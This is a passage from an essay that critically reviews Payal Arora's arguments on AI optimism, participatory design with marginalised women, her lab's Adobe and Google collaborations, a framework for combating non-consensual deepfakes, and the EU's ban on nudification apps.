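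Critics of AI also make her point about elites. An Indian researcher told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that India did not need facial recognition at airports and got it because rich Indians collude with America. A Brazilian described unlawful arrests after police used facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana. In both cases, someone else chose the tool and used it on people who had not weighed it against their alternatives.

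These critics, like the Ethiopian-born Birhane, make it hard to treat pessimism as a Western luxury. Arora could answer that they are privileged too, since 15 of the 20 interviewees had doctorates, but a critic's privilege has no bearing on whether the criticism is true. One of Arora's own examples also counts against the slogan, because it describes women who are pessimistic because of the risks they face. She told Abdelsattar that many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and abuse, and called this a rational response to an unsafe place.

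The criticism doesn't undermine Arora's narrower claim that comfortable people shouldn't shame others for using tools they use themselves. Arora says she once asked a room of self-declared Marxists which of them avoided Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, and nobody raised a hand. Payberah, in *Exiting the Vampire Castle*, likes this side of her book and compares it to the writer Mark Fisher's complaint that moral condemnation drains the energy of left-wing politics.

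Anuradha Ganapathy, the doctoral researcher who interviewed Arora for the Manchester podcast, makes a more careful case for hope. She writes that academics learn to consider criticism rigorous only when it is negative, and that critics trained this way assume users who enjoy something don't understand how power works. Ganapathy wants critique that can also be constructive, and one of her examples is research on digital records in Indian public hospitals that treats hope as a force for engaging with reality. But she also thinks powerful interests deliberately steer digital systems to consolidate their control, sometimes with deadly results, and she asks who stands to gain from hopeful research.

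Arora's funders include Google and Adobe, so it is fair to ask whether funding encourages her optimism. She told the Global Development Institute that some of her students feel pushed to fit cheerful findings, such as those about Vietnamese creative workers, into theories of surveillance and oppression. She compares this to her early work for think tanks. In that case the pressure was to be optimistic. A funder wanted to hear that children were learning chemistry and mathematics at the kiosks, so her team left out the games.

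### Optimism and "AI for good"

Arora criticizes donors and companies for deciding what poor people need. But she also praises AI for filling gaps that schools, clinics and governments leave, and many "AI for good" projects promise to fill the same gaps.

Part of the difference is user choice. Arora describes women in India who ask a chatbot what they can cook in fifteen minutes for elderly in-laws on special diets and children who want something else. These women choose the task themselves and can stop using the chatbot if it doesn't help. The villagers she met in the early 2000s got a kiosk whose tasks other people had chosen.

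But Arora also praises projects that institutions set up, not just tools that people choose for themselves. Her examples include diagnostic tools for health workers in Nairobi, flood alerts in the Philippines and an AI monsoon forecast that helped 38 million Indian farmers decide when to plant. The forecast gives farmers useful information, much like the crop prices on the old kiosks. She says such projects are different because they fit AI to a place and treat it as "a collaborator, not a savior". On this view, she objects to badly designed projects, not to the whole idea of AI for good. Yet she doesn't describe how the farmers or the flood victims helped to shape these tools.

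The chatbots also complicate her argument because American and Chinese companies built them for a mass market, from data in which, she says, most of the world's people are nearly invisible. If Afghan women and Indian pupils find them so valuable, then systems with a Western bias can serve people badly in some ways and still be the best option available.

Arora does not want choice to decide everything, either. She supports the India Stack, a set of public digital services for payments, identity and records, and Europe's plans for something similar. She warns that people will go back to commercial AI if the public versions are hard to use, and she admits that American companies are very good at making things easy. If choice alone decided, those companies could keep the power she wants to take from them. She therefore also needs a standard for who controls a tool and who answers for the harm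 it does.

Users can't choose what governments fund, either. If a government doesn't hire enough teachers, a pupil may have to choose between a chatbot and no tutor at all. Arora hopes that the popularity of AI tutors will shame governments into fixing their schools, but a finance minister might see it as a reason to hire fewer teachers. Arora herself mentions budget cuts as a reason to make the tools better.

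## Proposals for designing AI with the people who use it

Arora's lab borrows an Indigenous standard for who should control data. As governments and scientists published more data for anyone to reuse, Indigenous communities worried that outsiders would profit from it and share little with them. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, by Carroll and colleagues, describes how an international network of Indigenous data groups responded with four principles: Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. The open-data movement already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet these even if the people it describes never agreed to share it. According to the paper, such principles ignore history and differences in power.

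Authority to Control is the most demanding principle for a company, because a community that controls its data can refuse to hand it over. The Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland have elected parliaments that can represent them, but many of the people Arora's lab works with, such as working women in India, have no comparable body. Utrecht University says the lab's version, Data CARE, prioritizes representation, attribution, ownership and value for neglected communities. Someone still has to decide who speaks for a community and whether its refusal is final.

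Arora applies the same concern to cultural work in *Creative data justice* (2024). She asks who and what counts as creative once companies train AI on people's work, and she wants to consider creative labour, rights and learning together. A traditional weaving pattern (not her example) shows how these are connected. Generations of weavers have worked on it, but copyright law usually recognises no owner because the pattern has no single recent author. Young weavers also learn the pattern by copying their elders, so a ban on all copying would stop the apprentice as well as the AI company. Arora wants to value such work according to Indigenous systems of care instead of efficiency. Someone would still have to set a price and decide which weavers should get the money.

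Chateau, Arora and Herman (2025), in *Cross-cultural approaches to creative media content in the age of AI*, offer six concepts for rethinking creative work. The lab used them to organise a workshop in June 2025, and Utrecht University's *Event recap* defines them roughly as follows:

- Recognition: acknowledge people and histories that the creative world has overlooked.
- Resituate: put other ways of knowing at the centre.
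- Remix: rework existing materials and traditions in ways that challenge convention.
- Resistance: criticise the harm a system does and make room for healing.
- Regenerate or repair: support renewal through practices rooted in a community.
- Reimagine: picture futures outside current norms.

Chateau and colleagues intend these prompts to loosen fixed ideas about creativity. A product team could use them to notice whose work is missing while still making every decision itself.

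### Women who find work through apps

Arora and the media scholar Usha Raman founded FemLab, with seed money from Canada's International Development Research Centre, to study women in informal and app-based work. In *A feminist design manifesto for the future of work*, Arora and Raman (2021) want designers to start with how these women live. Poor families often share a phone, for example, and the woman usually has the least access to it and little privacy, so an app that assumes one phone per worker would fail her. Designers should then use pictures, sound and storytelling to work out with the women what needs to change, and use the women's own vocabulary in the interface. They should base the design on fairness, equity and care. In *The Case for Femwork*, Arora and Raman (2024) argue that databases and digital systems should include such workers by default.

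Arora, Raman and König (2023) also warn in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on women's work, that co-design puts an extra burden on people whose jobs are already insecure. They want designers to rely on ethical values and established guidelines for fair work as well as co-design. This is sensible, since workers shouldn't have to take part in design to secure basic rights such as being paid on time. They also call for networks of care and collective governance, which would give workers a say after the design is finished.

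Some workers have organised without a designer's help. The Third Eye's *New Digital Terrains, New Struggles* describes Rehana, a beautician in Delhi who gets jobs through the Indian app Urban Company. She learned to use Google Meet to hold meetings with other beauticians, which helped them organise a protest of about 200 workers at the company's headquarters in December 2025. A protest puts pressure on a company in a way that a design workshop can't.

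### Adobe's pictures of women at work

Arora told D+C that image searches for African children mostly return pictures of poverty, because aid agencies have produced such pictures for decades. She said most African parents would portray their children very differently. In its work with the software company Adobe, her lab tries to let people choose how they appear.

Utrecht University's *Diversifying the Creative Commons* lists one project as consultancy for Adobe on the theme "Women at Work", at three sites in India. In *Open doesn’t mean equal*, Gupta and Arora describe the part they carried out with Enable India, a large disability organisation. They don't name the company, but say it asked for "authenticity", although many disabilities don't show in a photograph. Enable India insisted on including women with visual impairments because data on them was already scarce.

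The women photographed a day in their lives, including their tasks, colleagues and tools, and helped choose the pictures that represented them best. Kritika, who is 37 and uses a wheelchair, wanted to look focused on her work but cared more about looking happy there. Riya, a 21-year-old design intern with a hearing impairment, preferred a picture of two-way communication to one of somebody talking at her.

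The women also wrote prompts for AI image generators. They rarely used labels such as "hearing impaired" and focused on their features, clothes and surroundings. Yet they all wanted the pictures to include disability aids, to make disabled women more visible at work, even though some no longer used their aids or had bad memories of them. This is a good reason to ask people what they want, because a designer looking for authenticity might well have left out an aid that its owner no longer used.

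The women had real influence over the pictures, but Adobe set the brief. Gupta, who led the research, says on her website, *Hi I am Siddhi*, that the project produced a framework to help user-experience researchers treat participants ethically and give them something fair in return. Utrecht University also lists recommendations on fair use and on extending the work. These accounts leave out how many women took part, what they received and whether Adobe changed a product.

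The lab's way of publishing data also fits poorly with the CARE principles. Duggal (2025) reports in *When AI models reinforce gender disparities, women rewrite the algorithm* that the lab releases its new datasets under Creative Commons licences, which let strangers reuse work without asking. This helps fill open collections with better pictures, as Gupta and Arora want. But the licences are irrevocable, so a woman who later regrets a photograph can't withdraw permission from people who already have it. The lab also makes synthetic datasets meant to show what fair data might look like, which requires somebody to decide what is fair.

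Utrecht University says a second project examines what low-income people aged 18 to 25 in India want to make, how they learn, which design tools they choose and whether they earn anything from their work. Arora also lists user research for Adobe in Brazil and India, in which she worked with the company's designers on creative AI tools. Neither description includes the number of participants, specific recommendations or any resulting product changes.

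### The ABCDE framework

The lab's most detailed proposal deals with non-consensual synthetic intimate images, which are sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent. *Deepfakes, Real Harm*, by Arora, Bhatia and Zarzycka, tells the story of Neeta, a 19-year-old in a Delhi slum whose ex-boyfriend used ordinary image-editing software to make fake nudes of her, which he circulated in 2019. She couldn't convince her family that the pictures were fake. Neighbours blamed the family for educating her and letting her have a phone, and made them send her back to their home village, where she had little freedom.

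In *Geographies of Hope*, Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) argue that laws and safety policies written in the West or China pay too little attention to what happens to women like Neeta. They propose a five-part framework.

| Part | What should change | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Coalitions of local and international feminist groups gain power that Western platforms now hold | Latin American networks that campaign for legal reform |
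| Beta-testing | Policymakers try out rules with the people affected and revise them | The Digital Rights Foundation's helpline in Pakistan |
| Collective rights | Groups as well as individuals can control data and seek redress | The Sámi Data Sovereignty Initiative |
| Design justice | Users help to design systems that they can understand and hold to account | A UN model that flags sexist posts on X, trained on Spanish-language data |
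| Empowerment | Policy aims for women's freedom and enjoyment online, as well as their safety | AymurAI, a tool that helps Argentine courts anonymise and organise rulings on gender-based violence |

Suppose a student in Lahore finds a fake nude of herself on Facebook and in a WhatsApp group. She contacts the helpline, which offers legal and psychological support and has received more than 20,000 cases. Putting someone's face on a sexually explicit image has been a crime in Pakistan since 2016, so her main difficulty is getting somebody to act.

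With alliances, the helpline, the platforms and the police would already have agreed how to remove such images and preserve evidence. These aims can conflict, because she may want the picture gone within the hour while a prosecutor needs a record of who posted it. The framework doesn't rank these aims or cover what the helpline should do if she is afraid of the police.

Software companies beta-test a product by giving an unfinished version to some users and fixing what goes wrong. If a policy were tested this way, her case could reveal a fault, such as a reporting form that rejects complaints in Urdu, and the platform could fix the form before the next woman needs it. Huang and colleagues don't say how to protect women who use a system during testing, or how to measure success. Possible measures include the hours until removal and whether the image reappears.

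Collective rights are the hardest part of the framework to apply to her. Huang and colleagues want groups to have legal standing in requests to remove content, so a women's organisation might file the complaint and spare her some of the exposure. But she may fear her own community most. They mention an 18-year-old, also in Pakistan, who was killed after a manipulated photograph of her beside her boyfriend spread. The picture put her in danger even though it was not sexual. Neeta's neighbours also acted collectively. Because the framework gives rights to groups, it needs a rule for when a woman and her group disagree, which it currently lacks.

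Design justice would give the student a reporting system in her own language and moderators who understand why a picture is dangerous in Lahore. Huang and colleagues also want developers to stop AI from generating such images. That could work for a company's chatbot, but it is much harder with a model someone has downloaded and runs at home. WhatsApp also can't scan encrypted messages for copies. The framework offers no separate solution for either case.

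Relatives, police and officials may tell her to delete her accounts, but Huang and colleagues would count her leaving the internet as a failure. They want to empower her to decide what happens next, and they call for binding duties on platforms and states. They do not draft those duties, so she still can't cite a deadline or threaten anyone with a penalty.

The article gives little evidence on whether these proposals would work. Huang and colleagues analysed policy documents, advocacy texts and media coverage, but did not interview survivors or test an intervention. The 20,000 cases cover many kinds of online abuse and show that people want help, but not how often they get it. Some of the group's earlier work draws on fieldwork, including Neeta's story. But when the lab held a workshop on the framework, the invitation in Data School's *Gen(der)AI Safety* listed designers, policymakers, technologists,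 activists, academics and students, but not survivors.

### Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

The article's criticism of European law is partly out of date. Huang and colleagues say that the EU's Digital Services Act mostly addresses harm after it has happened, by requiring platforms to respond to complaints, and that the EU's AI Act barely addresses gender-based violence. They don't discuss a 2024 EU directive that gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime if it is likely to cause serious harm.

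A ban on AI "nudification" apps also began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. An amendment to the AI Act introduced the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban targets the tool before anyone has made a picture, which is close to the approach in the design part of the framework. Huang and colleagues wrote before this change, so their description of the AI Act was fairer then than it is now.

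Their broader complaint still has some merit. The AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so it may not apply to an app available only in Pakistan. It also can't make a family believe that a picture is fake. Huang and colleagues cite research from Mexico, where more than 80 percent of cases go unreported despite a landmark law against digital sexual abuse. Even in Europe, the ban took effect too recently to show whether it reduces the number of images.

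### Consultation and control

Some researchers doubt that inviting people to take part changes much. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them power over it. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues found that projects mostly consulted people about details such as the interface and seldom let them decide whether to build the system.

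*The politics of data justice* (2025) adds that researchers have paid little attention to what participation means under authoritarian rule. Pakistan's authorities have used the same cybercrime law against journalists and critics, so an alliance with the police may help the student in Lahore but endanger the activists who support her.

By these standards, the women in the Adobe project had some say over the pictures but no evident say over what Adobe did with them. The deepfake project raises a different concern, because Google funded it and employs Zarzycka. The article acknowledges both facts but declares no conflict of interest. It criticises technology companies in general and calls for binding duties on them, but its examples mention Facebook and X and no Google service. NBC News reported in 2024 that Google and Bing ranked non-consensual deepfakes near the top of some search results.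 The omission doesn't show that Google influenced the article, but Google's search engine is an obvious place to apply the framework.

Arora told Duggal that "regulation is not going to cut it" because the technology giants have so much money that countries in the Global South can do little to redirect them. She therefore works with companies. Her lab, which an Adobe research head co-leads, can at least reach the people who design the tools. Her case against relying on regulation is stronger for Pakistan than for Europe, which can threaten to close a large and rich market. Persuasion also has a poor record. UNFPA's *Business and Technology* (2022) notes that business incentives had changed little despite growing attention to online violence against women.

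Duggal also reported that the lab would work with Google on ways for women in the Global South to seek redress for such images. The 2026 article offers a framework but does not announce a redress service. If Google published the recommendations it received and said which it had adopted, outsiders could judge what the collaboration had achieved.

### Public systems and local companies

Arora told D+C that governments put a lot of energy into infrastructure but give users little attention, so she fears that people will drop public systems such as India Stack for commercial tools.

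India's payment system partly supports Arora's view. The state built it and it is hugely popular, but in 2025 about four in five payments went through two foreign-owned commercial apps, Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe. People may have no alternative, however, when a service requires an identity check. When the state of Jharkhand introduced badly designed fingerprint checks for subsidised food, a trial by Muralidharan and colleagues found that people who had not linked their ID to the scheme received less food on average.

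Arora praises the smaller companies Sarvam AI in India and Lelapa AI in South Africa for building tools in languages that big companies serve badly. She describes Sarvam as part of India's effort to keep control of its citizens' data, and D+C adds that the company gathers and stores all its data in India. Local storage puts the data within reach of India's courts and government, but it doesn't give a Kannada speaker a say in how Sarvam uses her voice. Sarvam answers to its investors, who include American venture capital firms, and to the government, which chose it in 2025 to build a national language model with subsidised computing power.

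Arora describes Lelapa as more grassroots, backed by civic organisations and a broad coalition. Masakhane, a volunteer network for research on African languages that one of Lelapa's founders helped to start, fits that description better than Lelapa, which is also a company with outside investors. But Lelapa has gone further towards Authority to Control. In 2025 its researchers and their partners released isiXhosa speech recordings under a new licence, Esethu, designed to share the benefits with the community that produced them. The licence puts conditions on reuse, which gives isiXhosa speakers a claim on companies that want their recordings. How much they benefit depends on whether those companies pay and who decides where the money goes.
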